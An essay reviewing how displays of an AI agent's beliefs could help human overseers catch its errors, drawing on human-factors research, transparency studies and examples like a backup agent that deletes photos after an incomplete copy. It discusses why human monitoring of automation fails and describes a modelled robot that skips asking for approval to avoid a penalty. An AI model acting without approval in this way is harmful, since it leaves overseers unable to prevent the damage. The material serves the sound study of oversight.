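# Showing overseers what an AI agent believes about its environment so that they can catch its errors

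## What an agent believes and how an overseer could catch a mistake

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in an environment, such as a road, a web browser or a file system. Suppose someone asks an agent to copy a folder of 4,000 photographs to a backup drive and then delete the originals to free up space. The drive fills up after 2,000 files and the copying stops. The agent overlooks the error message, believes the backup is complete and deletes the originals, so half of the photographs are lost. Deleting the originals would have been right if the backup had been complete.

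One possible safeguard is to show an overseer what the agent takes to be true before it acts. The overseer is the person, or sometimes the program, that watches the agent and can stop or correct it. The agent's believed state is what it takes to be true of its environment at a given moment. The word "believed" implies nothing about whether the agent has an inner life. A belief display is any picture, table, sentence or sound that conveys the believed state to the overseer. For example, a line on the screen reading "4,000 of 4,000 files backed up" would have given the owner of the photographs something to check. In an automated car, the believed state is roughly a list of nearby objects with their positions, speeds and labels, but in an agent built on a language model it is much less clearly structured.

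### Believed state, reasoning trace and action log

Overseers more often see an agent's reasoning trace or action log than a display of its beliefs. A reasoning trace is the text that many language models write while working out what to do. An action log, which most agents keep, is a record of their clicks, commands or steering inputs. The main question is whether a belief display helps overseers catch more errors than a trace or a log does, and few studies have compared them directly.

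How an overseer could catch a mistake probably depends on the kind of mistake. An agent has a misperception when the state it believes in differs from the real one in a way that could change what it should do. This definition excludes the many false beliefs that are harmless, such as a wrong creation date for the photo folder, which doesn't affect the backup job.

An agent with accurate beliefs can still make the same deletion because of bad reasoning or bad goals. It might know that only 2,000 files reached the drive but wrongly conclude that deleting the originals is safe. Or it might know that the photographs will be lost and delete them anyway, because it is trying to free disk space and gives the photographs no weight.

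| What the overseer sees | Misperception | Bad reasoning | Bad goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed state | "4,000 files backed up", which a look at the drive contradicts | An accurate count | An accurate count |
| Reasoning trace | The false assumption, if the model writes it down | The faulty step, if the model writes it down | The aim, if the model writes it down |
| Action log | The deletion, and perhaps the error message that the agent overlooked | The deletion | The deletion |

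A belief display can help an overseer catch only false beliefs. If an agent had a terrible goal but an accurate picture of its environment, its display would show no errors. The reasoning trace covers more, but writers tend to leave false assumptions unstated, and the overseer may have to read pages to find one. The action log is usually the most reliable record of the three, but it often arrives too late to prevent the mistake.

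The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), written by a committee with military operations in mind, distinguishes display transparency, which gives people a real-time understanding of what a system is doing, from explainability, which gives them backward-looking information about its reasons. In the committee's opinion, people under time pressure will rely mostly on the real-time display, and explanations will mainly help them understand the system better next time. Where there is time to read, both can affect the decision. AI explanations that set out the entire thought process, which the committee calls "soliloquies" after Chakraborti and colleagues, tend to contain more than the listener wants. This gives some reason to expect that, on the road, belief displays will do better than traces, and less reason to expect the same for a software agent that waits an hour for approval.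 But it is expert judgement, and the committee says that researchers still need to find out which information is most valuable in real time.

### Two kinds of awareness

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have a term for what the overseer needs. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is around them, what it means and what will happen next. Mica Endsley gave it a formal definition in 1988, with three levels. For a driver approaching a stopped bus, they might look like this:

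- **Perceiving:** there is a person standing in front of the bus.
- **Understanding:** the person has just got off and wants to cross.
- **Projecting:** the person will be in the lane in about two seconds.

An automated car can go wrong at each level. It might not detect the person. It might detect something but label it a signpost. Before the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, a test car kept changing its label for the pedestrian. A car might also label the person correctly but wrongly predict that they will stand still. A screen that shows labelled boxes but no predicted paths would hide that last mistake. Endsley's levels also underlie the agent transparency model, a scheme for deciding what a display should contain.

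Researchers still disagree about how much situation awareness improves performance, despite the concept's popularity. The National Academies committee cites a meta-analysis in which Endsley found 47 studies where awareness predicted performance. Critics object that the meta-analysis included only positive, statistically significant correlations, which more or less guaranteed the result. It seems safer to count the errors overseers catch than to assume a better-informed overseer catches more.

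To catch a misperception, an overseer needs to be aware of both the world and the agent, including what the agent believes. People can easily be aware of one without the other. A passenger looking out of the window sees a cyclist ahead but doesn't know whether the car has detected the cyclist. Someone in a remote control room who sees only the car's own map knows what the car has detected, but not whether it is really there.

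Research on teams often aims at shared situation awareness, meaning that team members have the same picture of whatever they both need to know. The National Academies committee expects people and AI systems to form different pictures, since they have different sensors and interpret information differently, and it wants displays that bring the pictures into line. But a difference between the pictures can help an overseer notice an error, and that help is lost if the overseer simply adopts the agent's picture. If the owner of the photographs reads "4,000 files backed up" and accepts it without checking, the owner and the agent share the same false belief.

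One comparison at the start is not enough either. Lu, Raghu and Zhang (2026), who apply the theory of team situation awareness to current AI agents, argue that people cannot secure alignment with such agents by agreeing on a fixed output, but have to maintain it as plans unfold and priorities shift. Their argument is theoretical, but it fits the backup example well, in which the owner and the agent agreed about everything until the drive filled up.

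### Five conditions for a catch

For a belief display to lead to a catch, five things have to hold:

1. **The display reports the belief correctly.** What an agent says it believes (its stated belief) may differ from the belief that its behaviour depends on.
2. **The overseer has another view of the world.** This could be a windscreen, a second sensor or a look at the backup drive.
3. **The overseer notices the difference.** Having both views available is no use to someone who is looking at neither.
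4. **The overseer sees that the difference matters.** Displays contain many small errors, and most of them are harmless.
5. **The overseer acts in time.** The agent has to be stoppable, and the harm still avoidable.

Let $p_1$ to $p_5$ be the chances that each condition holds, given that the ones before it do. The chance of a catch by this route is then

$$P(\text{catch}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4 \times p_5.$$

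With invented values of 0.95, 0.8, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.7, the product is about 24%. Making the display perfectly accurate raises it to only 25%, while raising the chance of noticing from 0.5 to 0.75 brings it to 36%. The real values will vary greatly between a motorway and a file system, but a designer who improves only the display may be working on the wrong factor.

To catch an agent's mistakes, an overseer also needs a second view of the world that fails in different places from the agent's. Medical imaging is a useful comparison, though only a stand-in because its AI tools take no actions. The tool marks what it has found, and a human reader can look at the same image. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), an AI system served as first reader and a person as second reader. The second readers missed a cancer in 45 of 1,760 readings, and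 in 32 of those 45 the AI had missed it too. Plausibly many of those 32 were hard for anyone to see, and a second look at the same picture does little about that. In the other 13, the AI had marked the cancer, typically a small mass or a subtle asymmetry, and the reader dismissed the mark, so a person can notice a disagreement and still judge it wrongly.

Some agents act too fast for anyone to stop their first error. The National Academies committee describes "on-the-loop" supervision, in which nobody expects a person to step in before the automation errs, but the person can still switch the system off or change how it behaves. A belief display might then help the person prevent later errors, such as further bad deletions, even though it could not help prevent the first.

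### Why a missing object is harder to notice than a wrong label

Suppose a car's screen draws a box around a child and labels it "bin". The overseer can compare the box with the street and see the mistake. If the car has not detected the child at all, there is no box to prompt the comparison, and that part of the screen looks the same as it would if the street were empty there. To catch the error, the overseer has to check whether each thing in the street also appears on the screen, which is a lot of work on a busy street.

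Evidence from imaging also indicates that people are misled when an AI tool fails to flag a problem. In the lung cancer study *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023), radiologists had a false-negative rate of 2.7% on chest X-rays without AI. When the AI wrongly reported no abnormality, the rate was 20.7–33.0%. When the AI reported an abnormality that did not exist, the false-positive rate rose from 51.4% to 80.5–86.0%, which is at least as large a change in percentage points. The study shows that people follow both kinds of error, but it does not establish that omissions are worse.

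What an aid displays when it finds nothing seems to affect how many of its misses people catch. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, ran four experiments with 36 to 39 non-experts in each, who searched 300 mammograms for simulated cancers. There were 30 cancers, and the computer aid failed to flag 10 of them. On those 10 images, the aid showed no message in two experiments and "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely" in the other two. Participants relied on the aid too much in both cases, but they missed fewer cancers when the message was definite and appeared only when the aid flagged a cancer. If this carries over to agents, a car's screen should probably draw nothing rather than announce that the road is clear, which would be more misleading.

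There is also evidence that suggests wrong information does more harm than missing information. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) gave people a decision aid for a simulated process-control task. The aid worked perfectly for several trials, then gave wrong advice to one group and disappeared for another. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. But people can see that an aid has disappeared, while a display that shows forty objects and omits a forty-first gives no sign that anything is missing. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about silent omissions than it first appears.

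Experts can also catch omissions when they form their own view of the evidence. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (2025) reports 86 instances in which at least five radiologists disagreed with the AI. The radiologists were right in 76 of them, and in 52 of those 76 the AI had missed a fracture. This count excludes mistakes that most of the radiologists accepted, so it doesn't measure how often people catch omissions.

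Spot-the-difference experiments disagree about whether people notice additions or deletions more readily. Some have found that adults notice an added item more readily than a deleted one, but *Detection and identification of change in naturalistic scenes* found that people viewing photographs of natural scenes identified deletions best, ahead of additions and colour changes. Viewers in these experiments could compare pictures with and without the deleted item. If a car never detects a child, its display never shows a box around the child, so the overseer has no such comparison to make. Queen Mary University of London's *Spot the difference predicts model of human visual attention* reports that players of a computerised game were more likely to notice items appearing or disappearing than even major colour changes. A display that distinguishes pedestrians from bins only by the colour of the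 box could also make wrong labels hard to notice.

### Why overseers stop checking

People who supervise an automated system instead of running it themselves gradually get out of practice and lose track of what is going on, and they do worse when they have to take over. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem. Two related habits make it worse. Complacency is checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants. Automation bias is following the system's recommendations even when better evidence is available. Wickens and colleagues blame automation bias for the damage from wrong advice, and complacency for the slower and slightly less accurate diagnosis once the aid was no longer available.

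*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about process plants and flight decks, is the classic statement of the problem. Designers automate whatever they can and leave people to monitor the result, which people do badly. Citing vigilance studies, Bainbridge writes that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A failure may also go unnoticed because the automation compensates for a drifting variable until the drift is beyond control. Bainbridge calls it "an impossible task" for a person to check a machine that was installed because it does the job better than the person could.

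Bainbridge considered a screen showing operators the values that a process should have at each moment, and concluded that they would not watch it if the computer very rarely failed. A belief display has the same weakness, which gets worse as the agent becomes more reliable. Bainbridge proposed automatic alarms, with alarms on the alarms if necessary, but these are harder to arrange for misperceptions than for an overheating boiler. The agent that mistook a failed copy for a finished one had detected nothing unusual, so it had no reason to raise an alarm. The alarm would need its own source of information, such as a separate program that counts the files on the drive.

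## Choosing which beliefs to show

A belief display takes up screen space and attention, so it makes sense to ask first whether the overseer needs one. A display would add little if people could tell what an agent believes just by watching it.

### Can people guess what an agent believes?

People seem to be bad at guessing what an unfamiliar robot believes. In *Do You See what I See?*, Thellman and Ziemke (2020) showed 155 people videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot, across four experiments. In the basic video, someone puts a ball in one of two baskets, draws a curtain in front of the robot and moves the ball to the other basket. The robot is then asked where the ball is and points to a basket. Viewers have to judge whether the robot saw the ball move to predict which basket it will choose. An eye tracker recorded which of the robot's arms they looked at just before it answered.

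With an opaque curtain, 11 of 13 recorded predictions had the robot pointing to the old basket, as a person would. A person would have seen the move through a transparent curtain, but only six of ten predictions in that condition had the robot pointing to the new basket. That is close to chance, which suggests that the viewers didn't know what the robot could see, though ten predictions are too few to rule out a moderate tendency either way. Few predictions were recorded because most viewers did not look at either arm in time.

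Viewers improved with experience. They then watched a robot that behaved unlike a person, either finding the ball despite the opaque curtain or failing to find it despite the transparent one. Correct predictions rose from 26% in the first trial to 64% in the second and 69% in the fifth. Someone who has worked with an agent for months may therefore know its constant limitations without any display. An occasional misperception is much harder to learn to predict. The owner of the photographs could have watched the agent make ten good backups and still had no warning of the day the drive filled up.

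Thellman and Ziemke also had one group read a line about the robot's abilities before each video, for example that it could see through structures opaque to humans. This group predicted correctly 63% of the time, against 44% for a group that read nothing, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .106). Only the opaque-curtain video, taken alone, showed a significant gain.

This is weak evidence against belief displays. There were only 74 predictions, so a real gain could easily have gone undetected. The text also described what the robot could perceive in general, so viewers had to work out what it believed about the ball. Nobody in these experiments was shown a specific belief, such as "the robot thinks the ball is in the left basket".

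### The SAT model

Many designers of such displays start from the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, developed for the US Army Research Laboratory. By transparency they mean how well an interface helps an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. The model borrows from Endsley's three levels of situation awareness and from the "beliefs, desires, intentions" framework, an older way of designing software agents. It sorts what a display could contain into three levels:

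| SAT level | Contents | What the backup agent might display |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions | "4,000 files backed up. Next: delete the originals." |
| 2 | Reasoning, and the constraints and opportunities behind it | "The disk is nearly full, and every original now has a copy." |
| 3 | Predicted outcomes and their uncertainty | "Deleting will free 30 GB. Failure is unlikely." |

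An operator does not always need all three. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may need to see only the proposed action and its expected outcome. They also do not expect trust to rise with transparency, since people should trust an agent less if a display reveals that it is unreliable.

The model is a reasonable checklist for designers but a poor tool for testing whether showing beliefs helps, because level 1 combines what the agent believes with what it plans to do. If overseers did better with the level 1 line in the table than with a blank screen, researchers could not tell whether "4,000 files backed up" or "Next: delete the originals" had helped. Adding level 2 does not separate the two, because many constraints are themselves beliefs about the world, such as that a disk is full or a road is blocked.

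*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017) describes the SAT model alongside an older scheme by Lyons, which would allow a cleaner test. Lyons separates a robot's understanding of its surroundings from its purpose, its task and its way of making decisions, so an experimenter could show or hide that understanding while changing nothing else. The five studies in Bhaskara's review instead varied the overall amount of transparency. Researchers working on automated cars have come closer to such a test by comparing displays of detections, predictions and plans.

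### Six displays in a missile game

*Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey, 2022) compared six displays, two for each SAT level. The 180 participants played a game in which they defended cities by shooting down missiles. About 30% of the missiles were not heading for a city, and moving clouds hid part of the screen. In some sessions an agent did the aiming and the player could take over. The agent was right 80% of the time. It sometimes aimed at harmless missiles or ignored dangerous ones.

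Each group of 30 people saw one of the displays. The table gives results for sessions in which players had the display but no aiming agent. "Threats hit" is the share of dangerous missiles that players shot down, and "precision" is the share of their hits that were on dangerous missiles. Changes are in percentage points, relative to the same players' results without any help.

| Display | SAT level | Change in threats hit | Change in precision | Precision with the display |
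|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes marking each missile as a threat or not | 1 | −1 | −1 | 92% |
| Numbers giving the order of priority | 1 | +4 | +5 | 90% |
| Squares that grow with a threat's importance | 2 | +7 | +1 | 84% |
| Lines showing each missile's path | 2 | +3 | +5 | 90% |
| The agent's planned sequence of targets | 3 | −9 | −1 | 84% |
| A graph of recent performance | 3 | 0 | +2 | 84% |

The threat shapes come closest to displaying the agent's beliefs, but they did not help. The missile paths, which also convey something about the state of the world, improved precision significantly more than the shapes did, possibly because a path is easier to check. A player can see whether a line ends on a city, but a red triangle shows only the agent's verdict, which the player can only accept or reject.

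Different starting points may also explain the difference between shapes and paths. Players in the threat-shapes group already had a precision of about 93% without help, against about 85% in the missile-path group, so they had less room to improve. Even after their slight drop, they had the highest precision of the six groups. The difference is therefore at most a hint about design.

The sessions with both a display and the aiming agent are more interesting for oversight. In these, players who saw the threat shapes trusted the agent less than players who saw its plan, and spent more time aiming for themselves. (The paper's discussion reverses the finding on trust. It is also inconsistent about whether descriptive or prescriptive displays worked better; the figures favour descriptive displays for precision and are mixed for threats hit.) The agent was wrong a fifth of the time, so players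 may have trusted it less because the shapes exposed its mistakes, but they may equally have found the shapes annoying. Daronnat and colleagues measured how long players held the controls, which does not show whether they took over when the agent was wrong.

### Robots and planners for the army

Chen's laboratory ran its own tests of the SAT model, several with the Autonomous Squad Member, a simulated robot that travels with a group of soldiers. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, gave each of 45 students one of three displays. The simplest showed an icon for the state of the robot's own resources, such as its battery and communications. The second added coloured zones on the map for shelling, radio jamming and difficult terrain. The fullest also showed projected resource levels and faded out any uncertain zones. The experimenters repeatedly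 paused the simulation to ask the students what was going on.

The three groups averaged 78%, 78% and 76% on the questions they could all answer, with no significant differences between them. These averages leave out the questions about hazards, which the researchers considered unfair to the group with the simplest display because it didn't show hazards. When asked which hazard the robot had last passed through, that group scored 37% and the others about 80%. So, unsurprisingly, people did learn the robot's picture of its surroundings when the screen showed it.

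The study could not have shown whether participants would catch the robot's mistakes about the environment, because they saw the environment only through the robot's display. If the robot had put a shelling zone in the wrong valley, they would have had nothing to compare it with. Boyce and colleagues regard the study, which had 15 people per group, as a pilot.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of three research programmes, gives a more favourable account. In a later squad-member study, participants watched a virtual environment for threats while keeping track of the robot, and each used four displays. They understood the robot's reasons and predicted its future state better when the display covered all three levels than when it left out projections. Adding information about uncertainty brought no further benefit. But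 all four displays showed how the robot perceived its environment, so the study did not test what that information contributed.

The two squad-member studies also assigned the robot's beliefs about nearby hazards to different levels, level 2 in the 2015 study and level 1 in the later one. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (2020), a report for the US nuclear industry, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe found similar inconsistencies both within and between displays. They judged it premature to treat the model as validated, and noted that a control group that saw none of the levels would have made the tests more informative.

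Two experiments on an agent that planned missions for several unmanned vehicles are more relevant to catching errors. The agent recommended plans, and participants decided which to use. In the first experiment, participants were best at accepting good recommendations and rejecting bad ones when they saw the plan, the reasoning, and the projected outcome with its uncertainty. Participants in the second experiment also performed best with the fullest display, although they took longer to decide. Rejecting a bad plan is close to what an overseer does, so this is some of the better evidence in favour of transparency. It supports showing reasoning and projections alongside a plan, but doesn't establish what effect showing only the agent's believed state would have.

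The review's third programme in effect compared showing an action alone with showing an action and a belief. RoboLeader, an agent that helped participants guide a convoy of robotic vehicles, recommended changes of route. One version only announced the change, while another also gave a reason, such as "Dense fog ahead". The SAT model classes this as reasoning, but it also states what the agent believes about the road. When participants had no information of their own about the new route, the reason appeared to make them less complacent and better at choosing routes.

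A longer version, "Dense fog ahead, 1 hour", also gave the age of the information, and the benefit disappeared. This is awkward because people would want to know a report's age before relying on it. The review suggests that participants found the number ambiguous. Wording such as "this fog report may be out of date" might have worked better, though nobody tested it. In a further experiment, participants had information about both routes, and the reasons no longer helped in general. People who rated themselves as prone to complacency seemed to do worse when given reasons. A belief display may therefore not be useful even when overseers have a second view of the world.

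### Control rooms and systematic reviews

The most realistic tests put licensed operating crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments. Two of them tested automation of individual components, such as controllers, protections and interlocks (devices that block an action until it is safe). In those two, crews performed better when the displays showed what the automation was doing.

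In the remaining experiment, automation took control of the plant and carried out operating procedures itself. The researchers showed its activity on dedicated agent displays, and the benefits did not reappear. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution about extending the transparency principle to agents.

It is hard to say why the result changed, because the automation had taken over more of the work and the information about it had also moved to separate displays. If the separate displays were the problem, because crews had to look away from the plant to read them, better placement might solve it. If the automation did too much for anyone to follow, a belief display for a software agent would face the same difficulty, because such agents also carry out long sequences of steps.

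Reviews have not settled which beliefs to show. In the five studies Bhaskara reviewed, operators generally performed better when they knew the agent's reasoning, but further information sometimes made them worse. Chen's group reviewed largely the same experiments, so the two reviews should not count as separate evidence. Van de Merwe and colleagues later reviewed 17 studies, and *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) covered 81. Other researchers cite this work as evidence that transparency can help people use automation more accurately without taking more time or effort.

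In *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, Rajabiyazdi (2023) is more sceptical about transparency. Rajabiyazdi found 46 eligible experiments and grouped them by how many types of information about the automation the researchers had disclosed. Ten experiments that compared one added type with none could be combined. *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* reports that their results do not support the conclusion that transparency improves task performance on average. Rajabiyazdi had not yet assessed publication bias, which usually makes a benefit look larger than it is. Rajabiyazdi also ran an experiment in which 24 engineering students used a machine-learning aid to judge the condition of hydraulic parts. Seeing the aid's rationale did not measurably improve their performance, trust, reliance or workload.

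Newer work is more encouraging, at least for ship navigation. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 ship's navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* (2024), reports that transparency affected situation awareness and task performance but not mental workload, and argues that overseers need insight into an agent's reasoning.

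The reviews may disagree partly because "transparency" covers so many kinds of information about an agent. A list of decision rules and a battery icon both count, and an average over the two is not very informative about either. None of these reviews singles out displays of what the agent believes about its environment.

### The case against showing more

Reading a display takes time that an overseer could spend watching the world. Skraaning and colleagues warn that a radical disclosure policy for advanced automation will almost certainly overload operators. They cite an experiment from the nuclear series as a case where such disclosure distracted crews from their core tasks.

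People may also ignore much of what a full display shows. In the 2015 squad-member study, 11 of the 15 people with the middle display said they had used the hazard zones. With the fullest display, which had the same zones plus projections and uncertainty, only three did. Twelve mentioned the basic resource icon, and nobody mentioned the projections. The extra material seems to have drawn people's attention away from the part of the screen that described the robot's surroundings.

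Some people cope with more information better than others. *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025) found that greater transparency helped people use automation more accurately only if they were good at controlling their attention. A display that works well for a few selected and trained operators might therefore not help the general public.

Participants in several SAT studies reported no increase in workload, which defenders of fuller displays can cite in their favor. But a questionnaire about effort can miss a shift in attention, because someone may work just as hard as before while looking at the wrong thing. The 2018 review by Chen's group reports how well participants understood the squad robot, but not whether they spotted fewer of the threats they were also supposed to watch for.

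Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent has 40 beliefs about its environment, one of them is false, and the overseer has time to check five before the agent acts. If the display lists all 40 and the overseer picks five at random, the chance of checking the false one is 5/40, or 12.5%. If the display lists only five, and the designer chooses them well enough to include the false one 60% of the time, the chance rises to 60%, but in the other 40% of cases the error never appears on the screen. A short list is better than a long one whenever the designer can predict errors much better than chance.

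Showing too little can be disastrous, as Skraaning and colleagues illustrate with the Boeing 737 MAX. Its MCAS software pushed the aircraft's nose down whenever a sensor indicated too steep a climb. In two fatal crashes the sensor was faulty, so the software acted on a false belief about the aircraft's angle. Boeing had left MCAS out of the crew manual and the transition training, and the pilots could not tell what it was doing. By contrast, electronic stability control in cars corrects skids without notifying the driver, and it saves thousands of lives a year. Skraaning and colleagues see little reason to make it more visible.

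### A rule for choosing

Nobody has tested a complete rule for selecting beliefs, but the evidence and the definition of a misperception suggest one. A display should show a belief if it meets three conditions:

1. The agent's next action depends on it.
2. It has a real chance of being wrong.
3. The overseer can check it against something other than the agent.

The angle of attack that MCAS relied on seems to have met all three. It determined whether the software pushed the nose down, a single faulty sensor could make it wrong, and pilots have other instruments and sometimes a visible horizon to compare it with.

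Where several beliefs qualify, a designer can rank them by a rough estimate of their value. Let $p$ be the chance that the belief is wrong, $c$ the amount by which displaying it raises the chance of a catch, $L$ the loss if nobody catches it, and $k$ the cost of the attention it takes up. The belief is worth showing if

$$p \times c \times L > k.$$

$L$ is zero if the action does not depend on the belief, and $c$ is close to zero if the overseer cannot check the belief. The estimates will be crude, especially for $c$, since few experiments have measured it.

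Take the agent that is about to delete 4,000 original photographs. These are some of the things it might believe:

| Belief | Does the deletion depend on it? | Could it be wrong? | Can the owner check it? | Show it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The backup drive holds all 4,000 files | Yes | Yes, copying can stop early | Yes, by opening the drive | Yes |
| "Photos" is the folder the owner meant | Yes | Yes, there may be a similar one | Yes, from memory | Yes |
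| The owner created the folder on 3 May | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The files are on a disk the agent can write to | Yes | Hardly, it has just saved a file there | Yes | No |
| The backup drive will keep working | Yes | Yes, old drives fail | No, not by looking | Not as something to check |

The beliefs that qualify would fit on two lines of the screen. Their wording also affects whether the owner can check them. The owner can compare "4,000 of 4,000 files on the backup drive" with what is on the drive, much as players could compare the missile paths with the cities, but can only accept or doubt "Backup complete".

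Which beliefs to show also changes as the agent works. Before it starts copying, the most useful line would probably be the drive's free space next to the folder's size. An owner who saw "folder: 30 GB, free space: 15 GB" could have prevented the problem.

The rule works less well for beliefs that something is absent. An automated car's belief that nobody is on the crossing meets all three conditions, but Patterson and Kunar's mammogram experiments suggest leaving the screen blank where that belief would appear.

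### When the overseer cannot check

The owner of the photographs can't tell by looking whether the backup drive is about to fail. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) analyses a similar case mathematically. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a top shelf. Its sensors reveal that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed, so the grab will probably topple the stack. The human operator on the floor can't see the sensor data, so they don't know about the bracket.

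In Tong's example, the grab is worth 430 points on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not. The operator thinks that there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so the expected value is

$$0.70 \times 430 + 0.30 \times (-840) = +49.$$

The operator therefore lets the robot go ahead, and would step in only if the chance of a hazard seemed higher than about 34%. Asking for approval makes no difference if the operator treats the request as routine. Since asking also carries a 100-point penalty, the robot doesn't ask, and the stack falls, even though the robot knows about the danger and has the same goal as the operator.

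The solution in the model is for the robot to ask only when it has detected a hazard. If the operator knows this, the request is itself a warning, and the operator stops the grab. When an overseer can't check a belief, a rare signal with an agreed meaning is therefore likely to be more useful than another line on the display. An agent that asked for approval before every action would lose this advantage, because the overseer could no longer tell from a request whether the action was dangerous.

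This arrangement depends, however, on the robot being right about the bracket, as Tong's is. A robot that mistook a broken bracket for a sound one would not ask, and the operator would assume from its silence that the shelf was safe. Catching that error requires information that neither of them has yet, such as a reading from a second sensor or a report from someone who climbs up to inspect the shelf. The owner of the photographs could run a diagnostic test on the drive, or keep the originals until a second copy exists somewhere else.

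## Getting the believed state out of the agent

Displaying "4,000 of 4,000 files on the backup drive" is easy, but someone first has to find out that the agent believes it. The four main ways to find out are reading a record the system already keeps, making the agent write down its beliefs, asking it questions, and reading its internal activity.

One example can illustrate all four. An agent is updating a staff rota in an online spreadsheet. It changes 30 shifts and clicks Save, but its login has expired and the server rejects the changes. A small grey message reading "Not saved" appears in a corner. The agent believes the rota is saved and is about to close the tab, which would discard its work.

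### Records that the system already keeps

Automated cars usually keep an explicit record of their surroundings, because the software that plans their route needs one. Detection software finds objects in each frame from the cameras and other sensors, and gives each object a class and a confidence score. Tracking software matches these detections to objects from earlier frames and estimates their positions and speeds. The result is an object list, with entries such as "object 17: pedestrian, confidence 0.83, 12 metres ahead, moving left". A belief display can draw its boxes directly from this list.

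*Belief Modelling for Situation Awareness in Human-Robot Interaction* (Lison, Ehrler and Kruijff, 2010) describes a richer record for robots that talk with people. Each belief has an identifier, a category, a place and time at which the object is thought to exist, and a list of features with probabilities. In one example, an object is a mug with probability 0.7 and unknown with probability 0.3, and it is red with probability 0.8 and orange with probability 0.2. The record also shows whether the robot alone holds the belief, attributes it to someone else, or shares it with the group.

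The robot builds its beliefs in four steps. It groups signals from different senses that probably come from the same object, combines them into one estimate, matches that estimate to earlier beliefs, and smooths the result over time. Weighted rules guide each step. For example, something that feels cylindrical is quite likely to be the mug the camera detects, and very unlikely to be a ball. The robot stores each belief with pointers to the beliefs it came from, so an overseer who saw a wrong label could trace it back to the camera or the touch sensor.

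Reading such a record takes almost no effort, but building it can take a lot. Exact calculation with rules like these is generally infeasible, so Lison and colleagues use approximations to keep up with a changing scene. Someone also has to decide in advance what the record can contain.

Developers can add a record of this kind to a language-model agent. In *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a separate program keeps a probability for each possible state of the environment and updates it after every observation. The language model chooses actions using those probabilities as its only information about the current situation.

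For the rota, the program might start from an estimate that 98% of saves succeed. Suppose that the grey message appears after 95% of failed saves and, because of a display bug, after 2% of successful ones. These numbers are invented, but with them the probability that the rota is saved, given the message, is

$$\frac{0.98 \times 0.02}{0.98 \times 0.02 + 0.02 \times 0.95} \approx 0.51.$$

A display showing "Rota saved: 51%" would probably make an overseer check the spreadsheet. But if the designer had assumed that saves never fail, the 0.98 would become 1, the 0.02 in front of the 0.95 would become 0, and the display would show 100% whatever messages appeared. A record can also be wrong because it leaves out a possibility. If its only states are "saved" and "not saved", it can't represent a rota saved to the wrong folder.

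Writing out the possible states by hand is feasible for a simple game but much harder for the whole web. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) used hand-written states and update rules to study whether agents decide better when they can query an explicit belief, but did not propose writing them by hand as a scalable solution. Even a good record helps overseers understand the agent's behaviour only if the agent uses it. For example, if a single neural network in a car turns camera images directly into steering, the car might also produce a list of objects that the steering doesn't depend on.

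### Making the agent write its beliefs down

Many language-model agents keep no record of what they believe about their environment. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) describes how they receive the history of their actions and observations and infer the current state implicitly while deciding what to do next. An obvious alternative is to make the agent write out its beliefs at every step and then act on what it wrote.

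Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues (2025), in *ABBEL*, built agents that work this way, mainly to save memory. ABBEL stands for "Acting through Belief Bottlenecks Expressed in Language". Each step goes as follows:

1. The model receives the task instructions, its previous belief summary, its last action and the environment's response. It writes a new summary, and the prompt forbids any mention of future actions.
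2. The model then receives only the instructions and the new summary, without the earlier history, and chooses an action.
3. The environment responds, and the cycle starts again.

This suits oversight because the overseer can read nearly everything the agent knows about its situation. If the rota agent's summary reads "Changed 30 shifts and saved the file", the agent no longer has the grey message when it decides to close the tab. The model can still add assumptions while it reasons about the action, so the summary isn't quite the whole believed state.

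The bottleneck often makes agents worse at their tasks. Lidayan and colleagues tested three models from 2025 on five tasks, including Wordle, guessing a city and diagnosing a customer's technical problem. Success rates fell by up to 58% for DeepSeek R1, 50% for DeepSeek V3 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with the same models working from the full history. The researchers could often trace the failures to the summaries. Some summaries left out important information, while others included events that had never happened or bad inferences, such as the false assumption that a secret code could not repeat a digit.

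Once a mistake entered a summary, it carried over into later ones. The models corrected themselves when a new observation contradicted the mistake, but sometimes too late to finish the task. An agent with the full history could have gone back and checked. So the bottleneck probably makes misperceptions more common, though it also makes them easier to see.

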